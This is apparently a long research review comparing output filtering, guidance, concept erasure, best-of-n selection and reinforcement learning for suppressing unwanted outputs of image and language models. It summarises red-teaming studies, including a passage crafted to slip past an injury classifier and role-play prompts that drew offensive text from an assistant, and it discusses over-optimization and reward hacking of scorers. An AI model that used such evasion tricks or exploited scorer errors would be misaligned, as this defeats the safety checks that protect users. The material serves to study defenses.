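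Repeated rounds are impractical when unwanted images are rare. Once guidance has brought the rate down to about 1%, finding ten more examples requires labelling about a thousand images. An operator could also use repeated rounds with a filter, by labelling the images that pass and retraining the detector on them, but the study didn't include this.

### Rejection with the same detectors

Yoon and colleagues compared guidance with rejection on the fish and the bedrooms. For the fish, they used only the first-round detector, trained on 20 images. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 28.2% of draws, and 32.0% of the accepted images still had faces.

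These figures are enough to estimate the detector's error rates. Unwanted images that passed made up 0.282 × 0.320, or 9.0%, of all draws. Unwanted images as a whole made up 68.6%, so the detector missed about 13% of them. Good images that passed made up 19.2% of all draws, out of 31.4% that were good, so the filter kept about 61% of the good images. The same calculation works for the other settings:

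| Test and threshold | Accepted | Unwanted among accepted | Miss rate β | Good images kept (1−α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish, 0.5 | 28.2% | 32.0% | 13% | 61% |
| Fish, 0.8 | 25.5% | 29.8% | 11% | 57% |
| Bedrooms, 0.5 | 74.5% | 4.16% | 25% | 82% |
| Bedrooms, 0.8 | 55.8% | 2.30% | 10% | 62% |

The fish detector at 0.5 and the bedroom detector at 0.8 have nearly the same error rates, but 32% of the images left by the fish filter were unwanted, compared with 2.3% for the bedroom filter. Almost all of this difference comes from how often the base models produce unwanted images, because a filter multiplies the odds of an unwanted image by β/(1−α), which is about a fifth for the fish and a sixth for the bedrooms. With the bedroom detector's error rates, the fish filter would still have left 26% of its output unwanted.

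The filter would need a miss rate of about 6% instead of 10% to match the best guidance result on bedrooms (1.36%), if it kept the same share of good images. To match the best result on fish (1.0%), it would need about 0.3% instead of 13%. A stricter threshold is unlikely to achieve this, because raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 removed few of the missed faces. The detector must have assigned high confidence to most of its mistakes.

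When guidance used the same first-round detector, 17.8% of the fish images still had faces, clearly fewer than with rejection. Some of that advantage may come from the guidance weight of 5, which favors high-scoring images much more strongly than a threshold does. The 1.0% figure isn't a fair comparison because it also required two more rounds of labels and the extra steps.

The paper reports that rejection did worse on bedrooms than guidance with the ensemble, but this is true only of the strongest version, which used extra steps. In the paper's chart, guidance left 8.68% and 8.48% of bedrooms broken with single detectors, 4.56% with the ensemble, and 1.36% with the ensemble and extra steps. The last two values, 4.16% and 2.30%, are the rejection results, judging by their order. Rejection at the stricter threshold therefore left about half as many broken bedrooms as ordinary ensemble guidance.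 Rejection also used a more lenient rule, averaging the five detectors' scores instead of multiplying them. At a threshold of 0.5, an image could pass even if two detectors scored it zero.

Yoon and colleagues also object that rejection's low acceptance rates make it less suitable for real-time use. But the strongest guidance also takes a lot of computation. It adds steps that adjust the estimated finished image to raise the detector's score, and it runs each denoising step four times. The diffusion network therefore does at least four times as much work as it does to generate one ordinary image, not counting the gradients. Rejection takes 1.8 draws per bedroom at the stricter threshold and 3.5 to 3.9 draws per fish, though its running time is less predictable than guidance's.

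A very poor detector can harm guidance more than rejection. When the researchers trained a bedroom detector from scratch rather than from a pretrained image classifier, it correctly classified 71% of broken bedrooms but only 43% of good ones. Guidance with this detector left 15.7% of images broken, no better than the 12.6% without it. A filter with the same error rates would still reduce the share to about 9%, with an average of 2.4 draws per accepted image. Rejection helps whenever the detector accepts a larger share of good images than of bad ones. Guidance also needs the detector's gradient to point toward better images, even when the image is still mostly noise.

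These results don't measure how much diversity either method lost. The paper's only assessment of diversity is a visual inspection of sample images, which could easily miss a shift among acceptable ones. A guidance weight of 5 multiplies the probability of an acceptable fish picture that scores 0.9 by (0.9/0.6)⁵, or about 7.6, relative to one that scores 0.6. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 treats the two alike, but it wrongly rejects 39% of the good pictures, which also reduces variety if the rejected pictures are mostly of one kind, such as fish held in someone's hands.

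### Removing a concept from a text-to-image model

Much of the research on removing unwanted images from text-to-image models has focused on changing the weights so that the model no longer draws a particular concept, such as nudity, a film character or an artist's style. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, distinguish fine-tuning, direct weight edits computed by formula, and interventions during generation that leave the weights unchanged. A common fine-tuning method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), trains the network so that the concept's name no longer steers denoising toward that concept. Other work tries to make a model forget particular training images. For example, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReTrack*, train the model to turn noisy versions of those images into their nearest neighbors among the remaining training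 images.

In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared such methods with an output filter on removal and image quality. All ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available model from 2022. The filter was the model's Safety Checker, which replaces flagged images with black ones. The removal figures come from I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and the other columns come from ordinary photo captions. The CLIP score uses CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, to measure how well an image matches its prompt.

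| Method | Nudity removed | Ordinary prompts that return an image | CLIP score on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | none | 100% | 28.41 |
| Safety Checker (filter) | 81.00% | 99.43% | 28.25 |
| ESD (fine-tuning) | 80.99% | 100% | 27.76 |
| SafeGen (fine-tuning) | 58.58% | 100% | 28.33 |
| SLD-Max (guidance) | 67.64% | 100% | 27.28 |

The filter and ESD removed the same amount of nudity, but ESD lowered the CLIP score four times as much. The filter wrongly blacked out 0.57% of images, and giving each of those a score of zero would account almost exactly for its small loss (28.41 × 0.9943 = 28.25). Sampling again instead of returning a black image would probably recover most of that loss. ESD and guidance, by contrast, can change the images for every ordinary prompt. The filter's weakness is its narrow detector. On I2P prompts for other themes, such as violence, it removed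 only 15.75% of the harmful content, while SLD-Max removed 89.61%.

A broader comparison also favors filtering. In *Espresso*, Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024) built a filter that checks whether an image is closer to a phrase for the unwanted concept, such as "R2D2", or to one for an acceptable alternative, such as "robot". They tested it against seven fine-tuning methods on 11 concepts. On nine of these, the filter had the lowest score for the unwanted concept or tied for the lowest. For nudity it scored 0.15, while the fine-tuned models scored between 0.57 and 0.87. Das and colleagues attribute this difference to the I2P prompts, which don't contain the concept's name. Fine-tuning methods tend to depend on that name, while a filter examines the finished image. However, the test may favor the filter because both the filter and the measurement use CLIP.

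The exception was ambiguous concepts, for which the filter raised many false alarms. On ordinary prompts, its utility score, which is 1 for a perfect result, fell to 0.37 for both "Nemo" and "Captain Marvel". Nemo is both a fish and a ship's captain, and there are male and female Captain Marvels. Changing the phrases to "Nemo fish" and "Captain Marvel female superhero" raised the scores to 0.97 and 0.90 on a smaller validation set, without any change to the image model.

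Fine-tuned models can also give different results for the same prompt, depending on the random starting point. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) ran 200 prompts associated with nudity from 20 starting points each. The unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity in 3,408 of the 4,000 images, or 85%. ESD reduced this to 510, or 13%. Even among prompts that had passed a test with one fixed starting point, 7% of ESD's images from other starting points contained nudity. Another method, SalUn, produced only 88 images with nudity, but its CLIP score fell from 0.247 to 0.200 and its FID worsened from 17.8 to 23.0.

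Komaei Koma and colleagues improved this trade-off by using a detector during fine-tuning. For each update, they generate images from 20 starting points and train only on the four that the detector scores as most likely to contain nudity. With ACE, another fine-tuning method, this reduced the count from 491 to 60, while the CLIP score rose slightly and FID worsened from 18.5 to 19.0. They measured the results with a different detector, so that errors specific to the first one wouldn't inflate the improvement. CLIP scores and FID can miss other damage. In *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026), Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues found that thorough removal of nudity often made the model worse at generating the right number of objects, placing them correctly and giving each the right color or other attributes.

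An unwanted rate of 85% would also be a problem for a filter that redraws rejected images. The nudity filter of Das and colleagues missed 14% of unwanted images and wrongly blocked 1% of acceptable ones. If those error rates held for the prompts in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, redrawing until an image passed would return nudity about 45% of the time. Returning a blank image after the first rejection would reduce that to 12% of requests, about the same as ESD but well above the 1.5% that ACE reached with the detector's help. For ordinary prompts, redrawing is better than returning a blank image because nearly every rejection is a false alarm.

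## A story writer filtered for injuries

When nearly every rejection is a false alarm, an operator can make the detector stricter, and the main drawback is having to draw more samples. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested how strict a detector for text could be made. They worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, and wanted a language model to continue stories without adding any injuries. The injuries stood in for catastrophes that a future AI system must not cause even once, so the team aimed for a much lower residual rate than the roughly 1% that the best image experiments reached.

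Their generator was GPT-Neo-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights that they had trained further on fan fiction. It receives a prompt of three sentences from a story and writes a fourth. If the classifier rejects the fourth sentence, the program draws another for the same prompt, up to 100 times. The team did not modify the generator to make injuries rarer.

### Data and labels

A sentence counted as injurious if its most natural reading was that a person or animal got injured, or that an existing injury was worse than the prompt suggested. The harm had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. Contractors read each prompt with its continuation and answered yes, no or unsure.

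The training set had 166,210 of these labelled snippets. Few random snippets contain injuries, so the researchers searched for snippets likely to contain them, such as those with the word "sliced" near a weapon and no mention of food. This raised the share of injuries to 10%. During training, they counted snippets labelled "unsure" as injuries to make the classifier cautious. The classifier was a version of DeBERTa, a language model with 304 million weights, and it gave the probability that each snippet contained an injury.

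For the test set, the researchers took 100,033 snippets without searching for injuries. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. The labellers marked 2,447 snippets, or 2.4%, as injurious. The test set covers a narrow range of fiction for its size. Ziegler told Filan (2022), in the podcast interview *17 - Training for Very High Reliability*, that a sorting mistake had left the generator trained largely on stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy.

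### A threshold set by quality

The researchers wanted the strictest threshold that would leave the quality of the writing almost unchanged. They showed contractors pairs of unfiltered continuations of the same prompt and asked which was better, counting a tie as half a win for each. They could then calculate how often the continuations that passed any given threshold had won, without collecting new judgments. They chose the lowest threshold at which they were confident that filtered continuations would win at least 48% of comparisons with unfiltered ones, where 50% means no loss of quality.

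For the final classifier, this gave a threshold of 0.18%, so a sentence passed only if the classifier put its probability of being injurious below that. On 5,000 prompts, the filtered sentence won 49.4% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 0.7 points. The researchers had chosen the threshold to produce a score near 49%, so this result mainly confirms that their method worked. The more informative result is how strict the threshold could be before quality fell even that far.

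The score understates the filter's effect on the sentences it replaced. Whenever the unfiltered sentence also passed the classifier, the researchers recorded a tie without asking anyone to compare the two. This is fair, because both sentences are then draws from the same filtered distribution, but it made roughly three quarters of the comparisons automatic ties. For the overall score to be 49.4%, the filtered sentence must have won about 48% of the rest. Part of the shortfall from 50% came from 13 prompts for which no sentence passed in 100 draws, which the researchers counted as losses.

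### A residual rate of about 1 in 38,000

The final classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious test snippets, a miss rate of 0.08%, and wrongly rejected 24.5% of the acceptable ones. With an unwanted rate of 2.4%, the acceptance rate is about 0.976 × 0.755, or 73.7%. The formula for the residual rate then gives

0.024 × (2/2,447) / 0.737 ≈ 0.000027,

or about 1 in 38,000. The filter reduces the odds of an injury by a factor of about 900. With the bedroom images in the previous section, a filter at the stricter threshold reduced the odds of a broken picture by a factor of only six. It wrongly rejected 38% of the good pictures, more than the story filter did of the good sentences, so a high false alarm rate doesn't by itself buy a low miss rate. The classifier must also give nearly all the unwanted outputs higher scores than most of the acceptable ones.

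An estimate based on two misses is very uncertain. By a standard calculation, a count of two is compatible with a true average of up to about seven, which would mean a residual rate of 1 in 10,000. Labelling errors also matter at rates this low, because an injury that both labellers overlooked would count as acceptable text.

Both misses were borderline. In one, a character remarks that another "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which could mean he was hurt or only drunk. The other mentions someone's past life and so implies a death. The researchers judged the second "technically injurious" but far from a direct description. On ordinary prompts, the filter probably lets through plainly violent sentences even less often than the reported rate suggests.

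### Why quality held up, and what happened to diversity

The filter rejected about 26% of random snippets, roughly eleven times the share that were injurious. Rejecting so many had little effect on quality because a story can continue in many reasonable ways. If the classifier's score has little to do with how well a sentence is written, discarding sentences by that score is like discarding them at random, which leaves average quality unchanged.

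Other tasks may leave less room for false alarms. Filan contrasted the stories with the game of Go, where only a narrow range of play leads to a win. Ziegler agreed that the open-ended task made quality easier to maintain, and expected that a filter couldn't be as cautious on other tasks without a significant loss of quality. If a mathematical problem has only one workable proof and the filter rejects it, sampling again won't help.

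The researchers didn't measure diversity, and the preference test can't detect a loss of it because judges only compare the quality of two sentences. A filter that removed every tense sentence and kept the calm ones would still score 50% if both kinds were equally well written.

The false alarms that Ziegler and colleagues print give some reason to expect a loss of this kind. In one, a character reflects that someone could have been killed. In another, a voice in the wind threatens to take a man. Eight printed examples can't establish a pattern, but if the false alarms are concentrated in scenes of danger, the filtered stories contain less suspense. Ziegler told Filan that a story written one filtered sentence at a time would probably "get kind of boring at some point".

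The team tracked how far the filter moved the overall distribution. Before they had the quality comparisons, they set thresholds so that the KL divergence from the unfiltered generator was 0.5 nats. For a single prompt the divergence is −log A, where A is the acceptance rate, so 0.5 nats corresponds to accepting 61% of draws. This limits the total change but doesn't show which kinds of sentence became rarer.

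### Hard prompts use more draws

The classifier rejected about a quarter of random snippets but 50–60% of the sentences drawn while the system was running. The rates differ because the test set contains one draw per prompt, whereas the running system keeps drawing until a sentence passes. Prompts with low acceptance rates therefore account for a disproportionate share of its draws.

Suppose the classifier accepts 90% of draws for half of the prompts (the easy ones) and 20% for the other half (the hard ones). With one draw per prompt, it rejects 10% of the draws for easy prompts and 80% for hard ones, or 45% overall. If the program redraws until a sentence is accepted, an easy prompt takes 1.11 draws on average and a hard one takes 5. Together they take 6.11 draws to produce two accepted sentences, so 4.11 draws, or 67%, are rejected. Hard prompts take 82% of the draws, although they are only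 half of the prompts.

The same effect makes an average acceptance rate a poor guide to how many draws the system needs. If every story prompt had the average acceptance rate of 73.7%, the system would need 1.36 draws per sentence. It actually rejected 50–60% of draws, so it needed between 2 and 2.5. A few prompts can account for much of the difference. The 13 prompts that produced no accepted sentence used 1,300 draws between them, roughly a tenth of all the draws that 5,000 prompts would need at these rates. In a test of an earlier version of the classifier, some prompts of this kind were already about blood or a death, so almost any natural continuation would have mentioned an injury.

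Hard prompts also give the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If each draw has a small probability m of describing an injury that the classifier misses, the sentence that the program returns describes an injury with probability m/A(x). For the same m, a prompt for which the classifier accepts 20% of draws is 4.5 times as likely to end in an injury as one for which it accepts 90%. Hard prompts probably have a higher m too, because prompts about fights lead to more injuries.

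The figure of 1 in 38,000 does not account for this. It pools all the accepted test snippets, and hard prompts contribute few of those, even though each prompt gets one answer when the system is in use. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for the imbalance by drawing 100 more sentences for each prompt to estimate A(x), then weighting the prompt by 1/A(x). Their corrected estimate is about 1 in 45,000, slightly lower than the uncorrected one, which suggests that the two misses happened on fairly easy prompts.

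The correction makes the estimate very sensitive to rare events. If the test set had included a single miss on a prompt where the filter accepts only 1% of draws, that miss would have had a weight of 100 and raised the estimate to about 1 in 1,000. The researchers warn that they may have overlooked a few such cases by chance, so their upper limit of about 1 in 18,000 is probably too optimistic. An operator who needs a reliable figure should test hard prompts separately, or have the system refuse to answer after far fewer than 100 draws.

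### Looking for failures on purpose

The researchers also tried adversarial training. They paid people to find text that described injuries but that the classifier accepted, added these examples to the training data, and retrained the classifier. To keep the comparison fair, they removed an equal number of ordinary snippets. Of the 166,210 training examples, 18,910 came from this adversarial search.

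| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 2,447 injurious snippets | 2 | 2 |
| False alarm rate | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Preference rate against unfiltered text | 49.3% | 49.4% |
| Prompts with no accepted sentence | 4 in 5,000 | 13 in 5,000 |
| Time to find a failure with a software tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

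The first column shows that ordinary labelled data and a strict threshold were enough to reach the low residual rate. Adversarial training made no measurable difference on random text. It doubled the time people needed to find a failure to 26 minutes, but that is still short for a filter that misses so few injuries on ordinary prompts. A failure rate measured on random prompts is therefore weak evidence of how reliable a system will be when hostile users can reach it.

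These times apply to the classifier alone. The people looking for failures could write both the prompt and the continuation, including continuations that the generator would almost never produce. To get an injury out of the whole system, someone would have to find a prompt that makes the generator reasonably likely to write a sentence the classifier misses. That is probably harder, but the experiment didn't measure how much harder.

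### How the researchers later judged the result

A few months after the paper, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen "well short" of its target and that Redwood's first blog post about it had been too positive. The team had hoped for a system in which nobody could find a failure, but they still saw failures on randomly chosen prompts.

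People who deliberately looked for failures could also find clear-cut ones. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes producing a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, low enough to pass. According to Ziegler, the contractors had mostly supplied indirect and ambiguous injuries, so the classifier had few flagrant ones to learn from. He also suspected that much of the apparent gain from adversarial training came from the classifier recognizing the contractors' writing, which would give little protection against anyone who wrote differently.

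Readers disagreed about how much of this was due to the model's size. In a comment on the post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3, a much larger language model, also misjudged the passage when he asked it directly, but noticed the injury when he told it to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that the passage had been built to fool one particular classifier, so it was unsurprising that another model could get it right. The relevant test would be how long it takes to find a failure in the other model. Ziegler and colleagues did expect larger models to do substantially better, and both of the models they used are tiny by current standards.

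The experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning would have worked better, because the team didn't train a generator to avoid injuries. They mention reinforcement learning against the classifier as an option if redrawing proved too slow. This could have saved only a modest amount of computation, since the filter needed at most 2.5 draws per sentence and the classifier is about a ninth of the generator's size. Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter, suggested testing a fine-tuned generator alone and together with the filter, which would have shown whether the two miss different injuries.

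Ziegler came to think it would also have been better to study a fine-tuned generator and to count only vividly described injuries. A classifier can let an injury through simply because it doesn't recognize an indirect hint, but a generator has to be fairly capable to describe an injury vividly, so it should also be able to learn not to. That would have meant starting almost from scratch, and dmz explained that the team had moved to simpler tasks where a program could check for failures.

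## Choosing the safest of sixteen answers compared with reinforcement learning

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) compared selecting among a model's outputs with training the model. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, paid people to provoke harmful answers from four versions of an AI assistant. In one version, a program drew sixteen answers at each turn and kept those that a scoring model ranked as safest. For another, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to get high scores from the same scoring model.

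### Four versions of one assistant

The attackers, 324 crowdworkers in the United States, tried to get the assistant to say something harmful in conversations that mostly lasted one to four turns. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. They didn't know which version of the assistant they were talking to. In total they made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights.

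The plain version was a general language model with a single example conversation in its prompt. The prompted version had fourteen examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in its prompt. The selection version drew sixteen answers from the prompted model and showed the two that ranked highest, because the attackers needed two to choose from. The trained version was the prompted model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which takes its rewards from a model of human preferences.

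That preference model ranked the answers and supplied the rewards. The researchers trained it to give lower scores to answers the attackers had picked as more harmful. They also trained it on judgments of helpfulness, since an assistant can be harmless simply by refusing to help. Selection and reinforcement learning both used preference models of the same size as the assistant, so the two versions differed mainly in how they used the scores.

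Ganguli and colleagues call their selection method "rejection sampling", but it is best-of-n, which ranks answers instead of testing each one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses "rejection sampling" for a third procedure, in which developers fine-tune the model on the selected answers.

### What the attackers found

The selection version was the hardest to attack at every model size, according to the attackers' own ratings. The fourteen examples in the prompt made no discernible difference, and larger models weren't clearly more or less safe than smaller ones.

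The second measure was the preference model's score for the worst answer in each conversation. On this measure, larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while size made little difference for the other versions. At 52 billion parameters, RLHF had caught up with rejection sampling.

The improvement with size is therefore less certain than it looks, because it appears only in the score that reinforcement learning trains the assistant to maximize, not in the attackers' ratings. Choosing the safest of sixteen answers also maximizes that score, but its advantage appears in both measures.

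Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, and their ratings agreed with the attackers' and each other's at only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. About 50 people made about 80% of the attacks, but correcting for this didn't change the main results.

The assistant still gave many harmful answers with either method. In informal tests, the RLHF model also produced offensive text when the researchers asked it to play a malevolent character, an approach the crowdworkers' attacks didn't include.

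Ganguli and colleagues believe that selection did well partly because its answers tended to be evasive. This was their impression from reading the conversations, and the study didn't measure how helpful the answers were. Ranking can produce this tendency because it can favor evasive answers so often that they become usual, even if the model writes them only occasionally.

### How ranking differs from a yes-or-no test

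Suppose half of the assistant's answers to some prompt are harmful, 40% are harmless and helpful, and 10% are harmless but evasive. A perfect yes-or-no filter for harm returns an evasive answer 20% of the time. If the preference model always scores evasive answers highest, best-of-16 returns one whenever at least one of the sixteen answers is evasive, which happens 81% of the time.

Ranking also always returns an answer, even when all sixteen draws are harmful. With a perfect ranker, the probability of a harmful answer is therefore δ¹⁶, which is about 1 in 65,000 at an unwanted rate of 50% but 44% at 95%. A perfect filter limited to sixteen draws would run out of draws equally often, but it would then return a refusal instead of a harmful answer. If the ranker shows two answers, as in the Anthropic study, the probability that at least one is harmful rises to 81% at an unwanted rate of 95%.

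The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. Best-of-16 draws sixteen answers even when the first one would have been fine. For a million answers at an unwanted rate of 2%, it needs 15 million extra draws, while a perfect filter needs about 20,000. As with the GANs, training requires its computation up front, while selection requires extra computation for every answer. If training takes as much computation as generating T answers, selection will have used more after about T/15 answers, not counting the computation for scoring them.

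The KL divergence shows how far ranking moves the output from the base model. Give each possible output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base model's outputs that score lower. For a single draw, every rank is equally likely. The highest of n draws has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density:

KL = log n + (n−1) · (average of log u) = log n − (n−1)/n,

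because the average of log u is −1/n. At n = 16 this gives 1.835 nats. A filter would have to reject 84% of draws to move the output equally far.

This calculation assumes that no two outputs tie. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains that earlier papers treated the formula as exact, but later proofs showed that it is an upper bound. Ties can make the true value much smaller. If the scorer only accepts or rejects outputs, and accepts 98% of draws, nearly all outputs tie for first place. Choosing among them at random gives almost exactly the filtered distribution, and the divergence is 0.02 nats.

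### When more draws make the answers worse

Best-of-n can return an output only if it appears among the n draws, so it makes any output at most n times as likely. This limits the damage a mistaken scorer can do when n is small, but the limit rises with n.

Suppose half of the answers to a prompt are plainly harmful and get low scores. Another 0.1% are also harmful, but the scorer mistakenly ranks them above all others. The remaining 49.9% are good. Best-of-n returns a harmful answer if every draw is plainly harmful or if at least one is overrated.

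| Draws | All plainly harmful | At least one overrated | Harmful answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 50.1% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 0.002% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 63% | 63% |

Results improve up to about nine draws, then get worse. A yes-or-no filter with the same scorer would accept good and overrated answers alike, so only 0.2% of its output would be harmful. It would need two draws on average, and raising the cap on draws would never make its accepted answers worse.

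Researchers call this problem over-optimization or reward hacking. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how bad it can get. They measure the shortfall, which is how much worse the returned answers are, by their true quality, than those of some better model chosen for comparison. Apart from constant factors, the shortfall of best-of-n is at most

R·C·log(R/ε)/n + ε·√n.

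Here R is the highest possible reward, and ε is the scorer's typical error (root mean square) on the base model's outputs. C is the ratio of an answer's probability under the better model to its probability under the base model, averaged over the better model's answers, so it measures how rare those answers are under the base model. With more draws, the first term shrinks because a good answer is more likely to turn up, but the second grows because an overrated answer is also more likely to turn up. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the shortfall does rise in proportion to √n, so this growth is not just a weakness of the bound.

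Whether best-of-n is optimal depends on the largest of those ratios as well as their average. If the largest is a moderate number C∞, about C∞·log(R/ε) draws reduce the shortfall to roughly ε·√C∞. When the largest ratio is close to the average, no method using the same scorer can guarantee a much smaller shortfall. If only the average is moderate, in some cases no choice of n gets the shortfall below about ε^(2/3). For a typical error ε of 0.01, that is about 0.046 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants.

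Removing unwanted outputs is a favorable case for best-of-n. If the better model is the perfectly filtered one, every acceptable output has the same ratio, 1/(1−δ), so the largest ratio equals the average. Best-of-n can then come close to the optimum, but only if n suits the scorer's errors and the unwanted rate for each prompt, and an operator usually knows neither.

### A remedy that uses rejection

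Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, goes back to accepting or rejecting single answers. The program draws n answers and uses their scores to calculate a cutoff. It rejects any answer that scores below the cutoff and accepts each of the others with a probability proportional to how far its score lies above the cutoff. It returns the first answer it accepts.

A separate setting, also written β in the paper but unrelated to the miss rate, controls how strongly the method favors high scores. Larger values lower the cutoff, so the method favors high scores less. In best-of-n, the number of draws determines both how thoroughly the program searches and how strongly it favors high scores. In the new method, draws beyond a certain point make the result more accurate without increasing the preference for high scores. The guarantee therefore doesn't get worse as n grows, and with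 a suitable β it matches the best that any method can achieve, up to a constant factor.

The probability of acceptance also rises linearly with the score, which keeps the number of draws manageable. The number of draws can grow as e^(R/β) with the exponential rule from the first section, compared with roughly R/β with the linear rule. If R/β is 10, that is about 22,000 draws instead of about ten, again ignoring constants.

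The researchers tested both methods on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with up to 8,192 draws per question. With the weakest of four scorers, best-of-n made the model's accuracy on school mathematics 5.6% worse than a single draw, while the rejection method improved it by 0.9%. With the largest scorer, best-of-n improved accuracy by 13.1% and the rejection method by 12.4%. Many of the differences across the tests were not statistically significant, and the researchers used the best value of β for the rejection method in each test, which gave it an advantage. Huang and colleagues suspect that the gap was small because the answers were either right or wrong, the case where their theory predicts that best-of-n does well.

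Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, studied a different fix, which picks an answer at random, favoring higher scores, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. It also reduced over-optimization, especially with a poor scorer. An operator with a good scorer who needs only a few draws has less reason to use either method.

### Why reinforcement learning slows down on rare failures

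Reinforcement learning can also exploit a scorer's mistakes, and it has a further problem with rare failures. Each round of training scores only outputs sampled from the current model, so an output that isn't sampled gets no direct penalty. As training makes bad outputs rarer, it has fewer chances to reduce them further.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and proposes a solution. In one of its experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning used 250 outputs per update and about 400,000 in total. At that rate, a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would come up about once in 400 updates, and one with a probability of 1 in a million would probably never come up. Training could still make such a failure rarer indirectly, by penalizing similar outputs or making other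 outputs more likely.

A filter doesn't weaken in this way as long as its detector recognizes rare failures as reliably as common ones. The detector may miss more of the rare ones if its training data contained few examples of them.

Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries led to a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples.

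Zhao and colleagues' solution, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find the first one's failures. The second model learns to produce outputs that have low rewards but are still fairly likely under the first model. Each training step uses the first model's outputs for ordinary reinforcement learning and the second model's outputs to directly reduce the first model's probability of failure. As the first model improves, the second learns to produce the failures that remain. Its training objective penalizes it for missing kinds of failure, so that it doesn't keep producing the same kind.

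The clearest test used a very small model, DistilGPT2, with the prompt "This man is a" and answers of at most two tokens. Answers this short let the researchers calculate the exact probability of a swear word instead of estimating it from samples. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. With RePULSe, the probability kept falling and ended much lower, while the average reward was nearly the same.

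Two larger tests used models with 135 million and 1 billion weights and a mixture of harmful and ordinary prompts. Zhao and colleagues chose a strict reward threshold by reading examples, and counted any answer below it as bad. They also measured the average reward of the worst 0.01% of answers from the smaller model and the worst 0.3% from the larger one. They chose these percentages so that the rewards would be about as low as those of the bad answers, so the percentages give a rough idea of how rare bad answers were.

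RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and bad answers in both tests, although for the smaller model only where bad answers were already rare. It did this with the same sampling budget and therefore half as many updates to the main model. It also seemed to make the models more resistant to an automated attack that adds a string of tokens to the prompt, but the researchers tried this on only ten prompts. The advantage depends on training for long enough. With weaker KL penalties, which make training take longer, ordinary reinforcement learning with twice as many updates did better.

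The experiments didn't include a filter. As with the GANs, a filter using the same test as the measurement would have reduced the measured rate of bad answers to zero, here needing at most about 1.003 draws per answer. It would have to score every answer, but scoring a finished text takes much less computation than writing it. RePULSe is more useful when the operator can't run a reward model alongside the assistant, or when developers want to make failures rarer before applying a filter. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it also creates a new risk, because someone could steal or misuse the capable second model it trains to give harmful answers.

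### Diversity at the same reward or the same distance

A fair comparison of diversity would hold either the average reward or the KL divergence equal, since almost any method loses more diversity when it optimizes the reward more strongly. Recent studies measure this loss of diversity under reinforcement learning in several ways, but there seems to be no direct comparison with best-of-n at equal reward or equal KL divergence.

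Theory suggests the two methods should be similar. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* summarizes results showing that best-of-n sampling approaches the optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning in a certain limit. In earlier experiments, the reward under both methods also grew roughly with the square root of the divergence.

If the base model gives m answers the same probability, two methods with equal divergence from it leave equal diversity, measured by entropy, because the divergence is log m minus the new distribution's entropy. For 100 equally likely answers with different scores, best-of-16 leaves about as much variety as 16 equally likely answers. Reinforcement learning that moved the model 1.835 nats would leave the same variety.

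Much of the loss comes from consistently preferring one kind of answer. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent reinforcement learning from concentrating on a single strategy if that strategy's reward is far enough ahead of the next best. Suppose a model uses two strategies equally often before training, and the difference in their rewards is five times the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, the trained model uses the better strategy 148 times as often as the other. Best-of-16 favors the better strategy even more strongly, because it returns the worse one only if all sixteen draws use it, which happens once in 65,536 times.

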